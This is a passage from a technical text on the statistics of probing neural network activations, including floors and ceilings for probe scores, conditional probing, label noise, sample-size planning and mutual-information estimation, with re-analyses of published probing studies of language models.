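Garg tested the method on small transformers that learned to do meta-analysis, which statistically pools several studies of the same question. Each example had 32 studies. The network received each study's estimate and its sampling variance, σᵢ², which measures the error due to a limited sample, and had to predict the overall effect. The true effects also varied between studies, with a variance τ² that was not in the input. The best way to combine the studies is to weight each one by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network had to infer τ² from how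 widely the estimates scattered.

The attribute A was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The simple features B were the 32 sampling variances, the full input X was those variances plus the 32 estimates, and the hidden variable U was τ². Garg had generated the data from known formulas, so the floor and ceiling could be calculated exactly.

In the original data, most of the uncertainty came from real differences between studies. Garg then shifted the data so that most of it came from sampling error. These are the results for the largest network, with 794,000 parameters:

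| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| R² of the probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe recovered about the same share of the best possible R² before and after, although the encoding seems to have deteriorated badly if we look at R² alone. R² fell, but the best possible R² fell by even more. The share recovered rose from 0.78 to 0.82, which is well within the variation between training runs. Results were similar for probes of τ² itself. R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34 and the best possible R² from 0.76 to 0.40, while the share recovered was 0.84 before and 0.85 after.

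About four-fifths of the lost headroom came from the lower ceiling, which fell because the estimates contained less information about τ². A lack of variation was not the cause, since the shifted data drew τ² from a range three times as wide as before. A researcher who checked only the spread of τ² would have expected higher scores.

The squared error of the network's own predictions rose 12-fold, while that of a formula given the true τ² rose about sixfold. The remaining factor of two might mean that the network used its encoding poorly on unfamiliar data, or that lacking the true τ² increases error more on such data. The share of headroom recovered doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures only what Z contains.

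### Single cells, molecules and neurons

The same approach works on real data, but the floor and ceiling must be estimated by training predictors on B and on X. Garg applied it to scGPT, a network trained on measurements of gene activity in individual cells. The measured activity of a gene varies between cells partly because the cells really differ and partly because the sequencing machine counts only a sample of each cell's RNA molecules. This technical noise shrinks as sequencing depth, the number of molecules counted, increases.

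The attribute combined both kinds of variation, just as the meta-analysis weights combined σᵢ² and τ². The simple features were the sequencing depths, and the full input added the gene counts. Garg estimated the biological variation from one half of the cells and took the inputs from the other half, so the ceiling could not come from repeating the calculation that produced the labels.

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | R² of the probe | Share recovered |
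|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 human blood cells | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 57% |
| 20,000 blood cells, several donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 52% |
| 40,000-cell set, breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 28% |
| 40,000-cell set, lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 47% |

Nearly all of the difference between the scores of 0.81 and 0.57 in the first two rows comes from the floor. Sequencing depth alone gives a score of 0.60 in one dataset and 0.13 in the other.

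Garg concludes that scGPT encodes biological variation only partially. The evidence that scGPT fails to encode the rest of this variation is weaker than the evidence that it encodes some of it, because the probes received just the 64 largest principal components of scGPT's activations, while the ceiling used every input feature. The discarded components may hold more information about the attribute, so scGPT may encode more than these shares suggest.

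In two other tests, Garg added information to B in steps to see whether the conclusion changed. One test used TabPFN, a network for tabular data, further trained to predict the gap between two of a molecule's energy levels. Probes predicted each level separately, with R² values of 0.56 and 0.66. When B contained only the molecule's chemical composition and charge, the probes recovered 71% and 86% of the headroom. Adding shape, polarity and several other physical properties to B reduced these shares slightly, to 69% and 82%.

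The other test used recordings from a region of an animal's brain that senses the position of the arm. Neural activity predicted the force that followed a sudden push, with an R² of 0.75 in one direction and 0.57 in the other. Predicting the force from the arm's position and movement before the push gave a floor of only about 0.1, so the normalised scores, 72% and 53%, were close to the raw ones. The ceiling is less strict here because neurons may carry information about the arm that the experimenters did not measure.

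### Four claims about language models

Garg also re-examined four published studies that used probes to argue that language models represent something about the world. In three of them, the simple features were short runs of characters from the model's input text, and in two of those three they also included words from that text. In the fourth, the simple features were summaries of moves in a board game.

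The floor has a slightly different meaning in these cases. The name "Lisbon" determines a location, so a predictor with unlimited knowledge could score 1 from the letters alone. Garg's floor is the score that a standard classifier reaches when it learns from those letters and the probe's training labels. The headroom above it therefore covers anything the language model adds, whether by recalling facts or by computation. Garg set the ceiling to 1, which is exact for the board game and otherwise tends to make the share too low. An imperfect floor tends to make the share too high, because a better text classifier would raise the floor and lower the share.

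| Attribute | Measure | Floor | Probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, places worldwide | R² | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Location, New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello board, black/white/empty | Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Othello board, mine/theirs/empty | Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Truth, trained on numbers, tested on translations | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 | 94% |
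| User's gender | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 27% |

Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that Llama-2 encodes location still holds for the world and for the United States, where the floor was 0.46 and the probes recovered 63% to 75% of the headroom. The New York scores do not support it, because the largest model's score lies inside the 95% interval for the floor, 0.29 to 0.37, and the smallest model's score lies below it. Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number that indicates the rough location, which helps explain why the probes did better than expected for such a narrow range. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model did best on New York and suggested that still larger ones could form detailed maps of cities, but larger models may just make better use of the names.

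For the largest model, the probes recovered 86% of the headroom for the release dates of songs, films and books, 58% for the death dates of historical figures and 54% for the dates of news headlines.

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs, and each new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps. Othello-GPT is a small network trained only on lists of moves, and its developers used probes to argue that it keeps track of the board. Garg's simple features, which recorded who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago but ignored flips, gave 80% accuracy. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty reached only 74%, so its score provides no evidence that the network tracks flips.

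But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reached 99% and recovered 92% of the headroom, so the claim holds for these labels. Both sets of labels describe the same board, but turning "mine" into "black" requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot combine the two facts with a weighted sum. A nonlinear probe for black and white reached 89%, or 45% of the headroom. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes causal evidence. When researchers edited the board encoded in the activations, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

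*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) trained probes on sets of simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". A classifier given only the wording reached 99% accuracy on statements of this form. Presumably it learned one weight for each number before "larger than" and another for each number after it, which amounts to subtracting one number from the other. A probe trained and tested on number comparisons therefore shows little about what the network encodes. For statements that place a city in a country, the classifier's accuracy was 46%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

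Transfer between datasets gives better evidence, because wording learned on one topic rarely helps with another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on two sets of number comparisons, "larger than" and "smaller than", and tested them on translations of Spanish words. The probes reached 97% and the text classifier 49%. When they trained on statements about cities, with and without "not", and tested on negated translations, the probes reached 96% to 99% and the text classifier 50%. Likelihood can't explain this result, since true negated translations tend to be *less* likely text than false ones. (For Llama-2-70B the correlation was −0.89.)

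The training data still mattered a great deal. With the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 7% on "smaller than" statements, so it ranked nearly all of them backwards. It had probably learned whether the first number was bigger. The text classifier failed in the same way and scored 0%. The results still support the claim that these models encode something that correlates with truth across topics and negation and cannot be read from the wording alone. A text floor cannot rule out nuisance variables that depend on the model or its instructions, such as the obedience that caused errors in most of the lie detectors in the previous section.

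In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies between 94% and 98%. Garg's text classifier reached 92% to 98% on the same conversations, and every probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's 95% interval. The classifier matched the probes because Chen and colleagues had language models play users with a given attribute and told them to make sure the conversation reflected it.

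Chen and colleagues argued that their probes were not just picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. But deeper layers can make cues in the text easier for a linear probe to extract, so we would expect accuracy to rise either way.

This does not show that Llama-2-Chat has no internal model of its users. With a floor of 98% for age, even a perfect encoding could score only two points higher than the text classifier. The share recovered is also very sensitive to the floor, whose interval runs from 97% to 99%. The share is about 33% at the low end of that interval and −100% at the high end. In such cases it is better to report the floor and the probe score side by side and leave the question open.

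The floor doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' other evidence. They shifted the activations along directions learned by a second set of probes, and the model's answers changed to suit the new user for 93% to 100% of the 30 test questions on each attribute. For instance, when they set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the model's answer changed from offering direct flights to Hawaii to stating that there were none. So the directions affect the output, but the probe accuracies don't show that the model infers who its user is.

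In a better dataset, the conversations would contain clues to the attribute that take some knowledge or reasoning to interpret, rather than stating it so plainly. Removing every clue would lower the ceiling to chance.

### Choosing the simple features

The floor depends on which features count as simple. Garg tried three sets for Othello. The first covered only the square's position and the number of moves so far, and gave a floor of 62%. Adding which squares the players had used most recently raised the floor to 66%, and adding who had placed each disc raised it to 80%. As the floor rose, the share recovered by the nonlinear black-and-white probe fell from 72% to 68% and then to 45%. The share recovered by the linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" fell only from 96% to 92%, so that result depends much less on the choice of features.

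Barenholtz tried other floors on Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset. One averaged the word vectors for each place name. These vectors depend only on which words tend to appear near each other in text, and they gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, similar to Garg's result from spelling. Another floor used one fixed vector for each place, learned from Wikipedia's text and links, and gave 0.79. Llama-2-7B scored about 0.9 on the same places. Replacing the spelling floor with 0.79 would cut the share this model recovered from 70% to roughly half.

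If the simple feature were the country itself, the floor would be 0.96, higher than any of the probes scored. But Llama-2 isn't given the country, and a researcher might want to credit the model for working it out from a name. The Wikipedia vectors have a similar advantage, because each belongs to a place that someone has already identified. Spelling is the right floor for the claim that Llama-2 encodes where places are. The Wikipedia vectors or the country would be better for the stronger claim that it has a continuous map and not just a set of associations. Reporting the median error in kilometres also helps, because R² makes the threefold difference between the Wikipedia vectors (2,448 km) and Llama-2-7B (758 km) look small.

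Text floors take little computation because they need only the inputs and labels, not the network, and several recent studies report them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence only if it beats both the majority class and a text classifier. However, it compares these baselines with the probe's best layer, which favors the probe because that layer is chosen from many. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for who wrote a text, compares models at a fixed layer two-thirds of the way through each network. One of its four baselines uses 14 surface statistics, and another uses the average of the network's input vectors. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tries four kinds of text feature and uses the strongest as its baseline, which makes the test harder for the probe.

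### Conditional probing

Comparing a probe on Z with a floor from B can understate what Z encodes. Suppose a layer encodes exactly how far each voice's pitch is above or below the average for the speaker's sex, but discards sex. A probe on this layer would have an R² of only 0.16 for pitch, below the floor of 0.84, and the share recovered would be about −4. Yet anyone who knew the speaker's sex could work out the pitch exactly from this layer.

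*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) solves this by giving B to both probes. One probe also receives Z, and the other receives zeros in its place. The difference between their scores is what Z adds. When the scores are cross-entropies, this difference estimates how much usable information Z has about A beyond B, which is the counterpart of I(A;Z|C) in the previous section.

Hewitt and Liang had suggested that part-of-speech probes may do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second only because words are easier to identify from the first. To test this, Hewitt and colleagues used ELMo's input vectors, which identify each word regardless of its sentence, as the baseline B. When they trained separate probes and subtracted the baseline, the gains were 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits, so about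 half of the gap between the layers disappeared. Conditional probing also showed that the part-of-speech information that seemed to fade in the deeper layers of RoBERTa, a later language model, was only the information already available from the input vectors.

The gain from conditional probing still depends on the dataset. For a numerical attribute and squared error, the gain is the R² from B and Z together minus the R² from B alone, so it cannot exceed the headroom. When Garg applied conditional probing to the meta-analysis networks with linear probes, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 under the shift, and the headroom, also estimated with linear models, fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The gain divided by the headroom was 0.95 both before and after, although the drop in the gain alone would again have suggested a worse encoding.

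With a ceiling of 1, the gain divided by the headroom for the men's and women's voices is the R² within each sex, which was 0.80 for the network with 10 Hz of noise.

### Underestimating the ceiling

The share of 0.95 is well above the 0.78 that Garg found for the original data with the exact ceiling, even though the linear probe's R² was slightly lower, at 0.60 instead of 0.64. The share is higher because the ceiling was estimated with linear models of the input, which reached only 0.63, whereas the true ceiling was 0.82. Against the true ceiling, the same probe would have recovered about 73% of the headroom.

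An estimated ceiling is the score of the best predictor the researcher could train, so it is usually too low, which makes the share of it that the network appears to recover too high. This share can even exceed 100% if the network extracts information from the input that the predictor missed. Garg checked the estimates against exact values in the meta-analysis and in simulated single-cell data, and they were close when the predictors included nonlinear models and well-chosen features. Real datasets rarely allow such a check. Without a good estimate, using a ceiling of 1 is cautious when claiming that a network encodes something, but wrong when claiming that the encoding is poor.

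### Wrong labels

Mistakes in the labels lower the ceiling too, because not even the full input can predict random mistakes. If the label for a numerical attribute is the true value plus a random error with standard deviation σe, then

ceiling = σA² / (σA² + σe²)

where σA is the spread of the true values. Suppose that the software that measures pitch makes errors of 5 Hz. If the voices have a spread of 50 Hz, the ceiling is 0.99 and the errors hardly matter. If the spread is 5 Hz, the ceiling is 0.50. The probe in the earlier example, which had an R² of 0.20 at that spread, would then score only 0.10. A narrow range therefore lowers a score twice, since both the noise in Z and the noise in the labels become large relative to the variation in pitch. Dividing 0.10 by the ceiling of 0.50 recovers the original 0.20. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction of this kind for correlations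 in 1904.

When the attribute is a category, labeling errors lower a perfect detector's score more if the category is rare. Suppose annotators mislabel 1% of sentences at random. If half the sentences are questions, a perfect detector of questions has an AUROC of 0.99. If only 100 of 10,000 sentences are questions, the annotators label 99 of them correctly but also label 99 of the 9,900 other sentences as questions. Half of the sentences labeled "question" are then not questions, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.75.

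*TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) estimated such a ceiling for recordings of Tamil telephone calls, which a language model that accepts audio had labelled by whether the speaker had finished a turn. Santhoshkumar compared the labels with one listener's judgements of 197 clips and estimated that 97.1% were correct. The best detector trained on this dataset had an accuracy of 86.1%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 63.1%. The detector therefore covered 68% of the range between that baseline and the ceiling, compared with 62% if the labels were perfect. The difference is small, so label noise was not the main limit on the detector's accuracy. The ceiling is uncertain because it rests on one listener and so few clips.

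These calculations assume that the mistakes are random. If they follow a pattern, a probe can learn it and score above the calculated ceiling. Santhoshkumar's first labels came from a rule that treated any pause within a transcript segment as unfinished speech. The listener agreed with only 44% of those "unfinished" labels. A probe trained on them could have scored well by detecting where transcribers tend to divide a recording.

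Something similar may have happened with the probes for a user's age. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the age group of each imaginary user, and it agreed with the assigned label in 88% of conversations. Their probe and Garg's text classifier each agreed with the label in 98%. GPT-4 may have made some mistakes, mostly by confusing neighbouring age groups. But the probe and the classifier may also have picked up traces of the instruction that produced each conversation, such as habits of style that have little to do with age. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to 88%, which suggests that part of the original 98% came from the writing habits of a particular model.

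## How many examples are needed, and how should they be spread?

More examples can partly make up for an attribute that varies little. Take the direction in the activations that follows pitch with 10 Hz of noise, and suppose that the researcher already knows which direction it is. How many recordings would it take to show that the direction and pitch are correlated? The usual standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no correlation, and an 80% chance of detection, called *power*, when there is one. If the true correlation is r, a common approximation gives

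N ≈ 3 + (2.8 / artanh r)²

where artanh r, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, is close to r when r is small.

| Spread of pitch | R² | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 0.50 | 13 |
| 5 Hz | 0.20 | 37 |
| 2 Hz | 0.04 | 200 |
| 1 Hz | 0.01 | 790 |
| 0.5 Hz | 0.002 | 3,100 |

At narrow spreads, halving the spread roughly quadruples the number of recordings needed. Label errors increase it further. If the pitch-measuring software makes random errors of 5 Hz, the dataset with a 1 Hz spread needs about 20,600 recordings instead of 790. With a sample that large, even a correlation of 0.02 would be detectable, and almost any nuisance variable could produce one, so widening the spread is usually better than collecting thousands more similar voices.

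For a yes-or-no attribute, the size of the rarer class matters most. If a probe is equally accurate on both classes, the sampling variance of its balanced accuracy is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of test examples in each class. A test set in which only 1% of the sentences are questions therefore needs about 25 times as many sentences as a balanced one for the same precision.

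*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends using the variance measured in earlier runs to calculate, before a large experiment, how many examples are needed to detect the effect. If that number isn't feasible, it advises against running the experiment.

### Learning which direction to read

Researchers rarely know the direction in advance, and a probe needs far more examples to learn it. Suppose a probe fits D weights by ordinary least squares to N training examples, and the activations are normally distributed. On new data its score will be roughly

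test R² ≈ 1 − (1 − R²)(N − 1) / (N − D − 1)

where the R² on the right is the score of the best possible linear probe. The test score reaches zero when N = 1 + D/R². For the 3,840 activations of Gemma-4-12B and a pitch spread of 5 Hz, that is 19,201 recordings. With fewer, the probe would do worse than guessing the mean, even though 37 recordings are enough when the direction is known. With a spread of 1 Hz, the break-even point is about 388,000.

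Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can considerably reduce the number of recordings needed. An extreme version weights each activation by its covariance with pitch and ignores how the activations vary together. Suppose all 3,840 directions have independent noise of 10 Hz and only one follows pitch. After training on 1,000 recordings whose pitch has a spread of 5 Hz, this probe's predictions would correlate with pitch at about 0.12. The researcher could detect that correlation with about 520 test recordings, although the predictions would be of little practical use.

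When the network represents an attribute strongly, a few examples may be enough. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost disappeared.

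Adding negatives should give only a limited gain. If the classes are equally variable, the variance of the difference between their averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, so even unlimited negatives can only halve it compared with a balanced set that has the same number of positives. Reducing it further requires more positives. For spam, Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra positives, which at best helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Generating 10 or 20 times as many made the probes worse, perhaps because they learned the model's writing style.

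### Choosing a size from a pilot study

Many probing studies compare two networks or two layers, and then the necessary number of examples depends on the gap between their scores. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train both probes on a small pilot dataset and measure the gap in accuracy.
2. Take half the gap as the most that either probe's accuracy may fall short of the best that a probe of its type could reach. If neither falls short by more, their order cannot reverse.
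3. Put this figure into a *generalisation bound*, a formula that limits the shortfall for a given number of training examples, and solve for that number.
4. Add validation and test sets in fixed proportion.

With accuracy as the score, their bound gives

N = 8 ln(2F/δ) / gap²

where F is the number of different probes that could result from training and δ is the permitted chance of failure, which they set at one in 100 million.

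One case study compared BERT with a copy briefly trained on scrambled text. The probes had to detect whether two words in a sentence had swapped places. The gap between the two models was 9 to 15 percentage points, depending on the size of the pilot, and the formula gave a recommended training set of 17,331 to 49,647 examples.

To find out how many examples were necessary, they drew repeated samples from the test data and applied McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that exactly one of the two probes gets right. A set of 1,024 training examples and 256 test examples gave enough statistical power, so the recommendations were 17 to 48 times too large.

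The formula is also very sensitive to the pilot. Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with GloVe, which gives each word a fixed vector, on detecting tense, and the gap ranged from 0.9 to 4.9 points. The recommended number of examples ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million, but 16,384 training examples and 4,096 test examples were enough.

Zhu and colleagues miscounted the possible probes. A linear probe on D activations has D + 1 weights, and each 32-bit weight can take 2³² values, so the number of possible probes, F, should be 2 to the power 32(D + 1). They used 2³² × (D + 1). With the correct count, their formula would require roughly 350 times as much data, or nearly 8 million examples instead of the 22,263 they recommended. Their recommendations were large enough in practice, but the bound does not guarantee that.

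The simulations are more useful than the bound. A quick approximation to them is

test examples ≈ 8 × (share that exactly one probe gets right) / gap²

If exactly one of two probes is right on 20% of the examples, detecting a 3-point gap in their accuracy takes about 1,800 test examples, and detecting a 13-point gap takes about 95. These figures account only for the sampling error of the test set. Another training set could produce different probes and a different gap.

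### Rankings that change with the size of the dataset

A representation that looks best with a small dataset can look worst with a large one. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) trained probes to recognise handwritten digits from three representations: the raw pixels, the activations of a network trained on photographs, and the compressed code of an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input). They measured the probes' cross-entropy, where lower is better, in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

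| Representation | Loss with 60 examples | Loss with 31,936 examples | Examples needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 |
| Autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 |

The autoencoder's code is the best of the three with 60 examples and the worst with 31,936. Whitney and colleagues found a similar reversal in ELMo when they probed for parts of speech. The input layer had a lower loss than the second layer with 461 examples (0.75 against 0.87), but a much higher loss with 474,838 (0.17 against 0.09).

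In their theoretical example, the label is 1 if an odd number of certain hidden positions in a string of d bits contain a 1. One representation is the label itself with occasional random errors, and the other is the original string. With few examples, the noisy label is better because a probe can use it immediately. With somewhat more than d examples, a probe on the string can learn exactly which positions matter and make no more mistakes. A small dataset therefore favours the representation whose information is easier to extract, even when a larger dataset would favour the one whose information is complete.

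Whitney and colleagues recommend choosing a target loss and reporting how many examples the probe needs to reach it, as in the last column. When the dataset is too small to reach the target, the result is a lower limit, such as "more than 60", rather than a premature ranking. They also propose a measure that adds up the loss above the target as the training set grows.

The target loss has to depend on how much the attribute varies. A loss of 0.1 nats is demanding for ten digits. But if only 1% of sentences are questions, a probe that doesn't use the activations and always gives a 1% probability of a question has a loss of 0.056 nats, which meets the target.

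### Covering different kinds of example

The right number also depends on whether examples of one kind help the probe with another. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (October 2026), Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 conversations written by language models. The probes had to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that followed the user's instructions. Each attribute had four to six test sets with different kinds of conversation, such as medical transcripts and chatbot logs for high-stakes situations.

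Checkervarty fitted a curve to the AUROC as the training set grew and found the *half-gain size*, the number of examples that gives half of the eventual improvement. The median was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for following instructions. One set of instruction probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT scored 0.72 with 80 examples and 0.93 with 590, so a researcher who stopped at 80 would have badly underestimated what the activations contain.

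When the training examples were all the same kind of conversation as the test set, following instructions was not much harder to learn, and the half-gain size was between 7 and 17 for all three attributes. The attributes differed in how well their probes transferred to other kinds of conversation. A probe trained on one kind of generated conversation had an average AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds for high-stakes situations, but 0.80 for following instructions.

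From this Checkervarty derives a rule for planning. If there are K kinds of example and the AUROC on other kinds is T, multiply the number needed for one kind by

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

The multiplier is 1 if transfer is perfect and K if it is no better than chance. For the six kinds of instruction example, where T is 0.80, the rule predicts a multiplier of 3, but the measured one was about 5. The rule was accurate to within a factor of two on 12 of 14 test sets with real conversations and 8 of 13 with generated ones. It predicts only the half-gain size, and a probe needs several times that many examples to approach its best score. The evidence covers only three attributes.

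For a numerical attribute, the equivalent problem is having too few examples at the extremes. Suppose a researcher wants 1,000 voices between 100 and 300 Hz. If their pitches follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 Hz and a standard deviation of 33 Hz, only about 23 will be above 267 Hz. An even spread would put 167 there. It would also have three times the variance, so the researcher would need only about a third as many voices to detect a weak linear encoding.

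Placing half the voices at 100 Hz and half at 300 Hz would reduce the number of voices needed by another factor of three, but the researcher could not tell whether the activations change smoothly with pitch or only separate low voices from high ones. Spreading the voices evenly across the range is usually a good compromise.

### Estimating mutual information from counts

Small samples make mutual information look too large if the researcher estimates it from counts. Suppose a speech network turns each clip into one of 2,048 tokens, and the researcher divides pitch into 20 bins. To compute the *plug-in estimate*, the researcher counts how often each token occurs with each bin and puts the observed proportions into the formula for mutual information. Even if tokens and pitch are unrelated, chance will make some pairs more common than others, which raises the estimate. In the extreme case, if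 every token occurs only once, each token appears to determine the pitch bin exactly.

When there are many examples for every combination, the average overestimate is approximately

bias ≈ (K_Z − 1)(K_A − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where K_Z is the number of tokens and K_A the number of bins. With 10,000 clips, this gives 2,047 × 19 / 13,863 = 2.8 bits, out of a maximum of 4.3. But 40,960 combinations share these 10,000 clips, so the approximation is unreliable. Hutter and Zaffalon (2008), in *Distribution of Mutual Information from Complete and Incomplete Data*, derive a correction of the same size by Bayesian methods, and they warn that their approximations are good only when there are many more examples than combinations. If tokens and bins are all equally common and unrelated, a direct calculation gives an overestimate of about 2.1 bits.

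Ustaomeroglu and colleagues give this formula with a minus sign in their appendix, so their correction adds the bias again instead of removing it. They report that their samples were large enough to make the bias very small, but using their correction on a small dataset would make the error worse.

Reducing the bias to 0.05 bits would take about 560,000 clips. The researcher could instead use two pitch bins, which cuts the bias to about 0.15 bits but reduces the maximum information to 1 bit. Guarantees require far more data. Under a formula in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013), the required sample size grows in proportion to the number of combinations. The researcher would need about 5.7 million clips to be 95% sure that the observed proportions differ from the true probabilities by a total of no more than 0.1.

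Shuffling the pitch labels gives a better baseline than the formula. The researcher shuffles them many times, recalculates the estimate each time, and checks whether the real estimate is higher than nearly all those from shuffled labels. This is a valid test for any association, provided that the clips are independent.

Subtracting the shuffled average to estimate the information is less safe. If each token determined the pitch bin perfectly, the plug-in estimate would already be close to the correct 4.3 bits, and subtracting 2.1 would leave only 2.2. A probe scored on separate test data avoids the upward bias, because having too few training examples raises its cross-entropy and so lowers the estimate.

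### Neural estimators and guaranteed bounds

*Variational estimators* avoid counting by training a neural network to make a bound on mutual information as tight as possible. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, checked whether such estimates obey three basic properties of mutual information:

- The estimate should be zero for unrelated variables.
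- Processing a variable should never increase the information it carries.
- Two independent copies of a pair of variables should carry twice the information of one.

No existing estimator tested on images passed all three tests. Those that model the probability distributions failed the first two and did badly when the true information was low, which is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to show that an attribute is absent. Those that estimate a ratio of probabilities directly failed the third and did badly when the information was high.

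Song and Ermon also proved that, even with the ideal network, the variance of some popular estimators is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true information in nats and n is the number of examples in a batch. At 10 nats, this minimum is about 22,000/n. For 20 pitch bins, I is at most 3 nats and the minimum is at most 19/n, so this problem matters little for simple attributes. Another estimator, contrastive predictive coding, has lower variance, but its estimate can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 6 bits for a batch of 64 examples.

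McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a lower bound on mutual information computed from N examples, by any method, will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats if it must hold with 99% confidence whatever the distribution of the data. Roughly, if a variable has many more than N² equally likely values, a sample of N will probably contain no repeats. We then can't tell from the sample whether the number of values is a little above that or astronomically large, so we can't certify an entropy much above ln N² = 2 ln N. The same limit applies to mutual information, which cannot exceed the entropy.

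With 10,000 examples, the limit is about 34 bits. This is enough for 20 pitch bins, which carry at most 4.3 bits, but the limit matters when measuring the information shared by two whole layers, where certifying 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion examples. Methods that make assumptions about the distribution can give larger estimates, but the reliability of those estimates depends on the assumptions.

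### Many clips from few speakers

All these calculations treat the examples as independent. Ten thousand clips from 20 speakers contain much less evidence than clips from 10,000 speakers, because each person's clips have similar pitches and may also have similar noise in Z. A standard approximation for the effective sample size when testing a correlation is

effective N ≈ N / (1 + (m − 1) ρ_A ρ_n)

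where m is the number of clips per speaker, ρ_A is the share of the variance in pitch that lies between speakers, and ρ_n is the same share for the noise. If ρ_A is 0.8 and ρ_n is 0.3, 10,000 clips from 20 speakers are worth about 83 independent ones. The same number from 1,000 speakers would be worth about 3,200. Recording more people therefore helps much more than recording the same people for longer.

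How the attribute is defined also affects the effective sample size. Tanibata and colleagues probed speaker-relative pitch, which hardly varies between speakers, so clustering reduces the effective sample much less than it does for pitch in hertz. Their six test speakers are still a small sample of how voices differ.

Sentence templates have the same effect. A thousand statements of the form "The city of X is in Y" can show whether a probe works on new cities, but they are only one example of a template. If the same template appears in training and test, the score does not show whether the probe would work on other wording. Researchers should put all examples from the same speaker, template or source on one side of the split, and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole groups instead of individual examples.

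*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) studied whether Gemma-4-31B represents the path it does not choose. The model read descriptions of small branching networks of paths and picked one of two starting moves. Each dataset had 4,800 descriptions, but these were 16 variations on each of 300 originals. Sion kept all the variations of an original together when splitting the data and when resampling it to calculate confidence intervals.

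Pairing examples can also change the chance level. In a later experiment, Sion planned to count a success only when the probe chose correctly between two options for both members of a pair. The correct option differed between the two members, so a probe that always gave them different answers would get both right 50% of the time by chance, compared with 25% for two independent guesses. Sion noticed this in simulations before collecting the activations and switched to scoring each member separately against 50%.

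### Accuracy below chance

A probe on a balanced dataset sometimes scores well below 50%, even though a score near 50% would be expected if the activations contained nothing useful. This happened when researchers probed a copy of Llama-2-13B with scrambled weights for the truth of statements about cities. They used 1,500 statements and 1,500 negated ones, and trained the probe on a random 80% of them. The score was probably low because the dataset was balanced within small groups, so the training and test sets were not independent.

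Suppose there are ten statements about India, five true and five false, and eight are randomly assigned to the training set and two to the test set. If both test statements are true, the training set has three true statements and five false ones, so a probe that recognises only the word "India" will learn to answer "false" and get both wrong. If both are false, it will learn to answer "true" and again get both wrong. The two test statements have the same label 44% of the time. Otherwise, the training statements are evenly split between true and false, and the probe can only guess. Its average accuracy is therefore 0.56 × 50% = 28%.

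With thousands of activations and only a few thousand statements, a probe can easily learn many such accidental associations. In a follow-up test with 10,000 independently generated inputs, accuracies far below 50% did not recur. Another solution is to put all the statements about a given country in either the training set or the test set, so the probe cannot learn anything about India in training that is wrong in the test set.

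Besides affecting scrambled networks, this dependence can lower a real probe's score when the encoding is genuine but weak. A control may also score below 50%, which exaggerates the real probe's advantage over it. But a score far below chance can have a different cause. The probe that scored 7% on "smaller than" statements after training on "larger than" ones had learned a real feature of the sentences whose relation to the labels was reversed in the test set, and more data of the same kind would not have corrected it.

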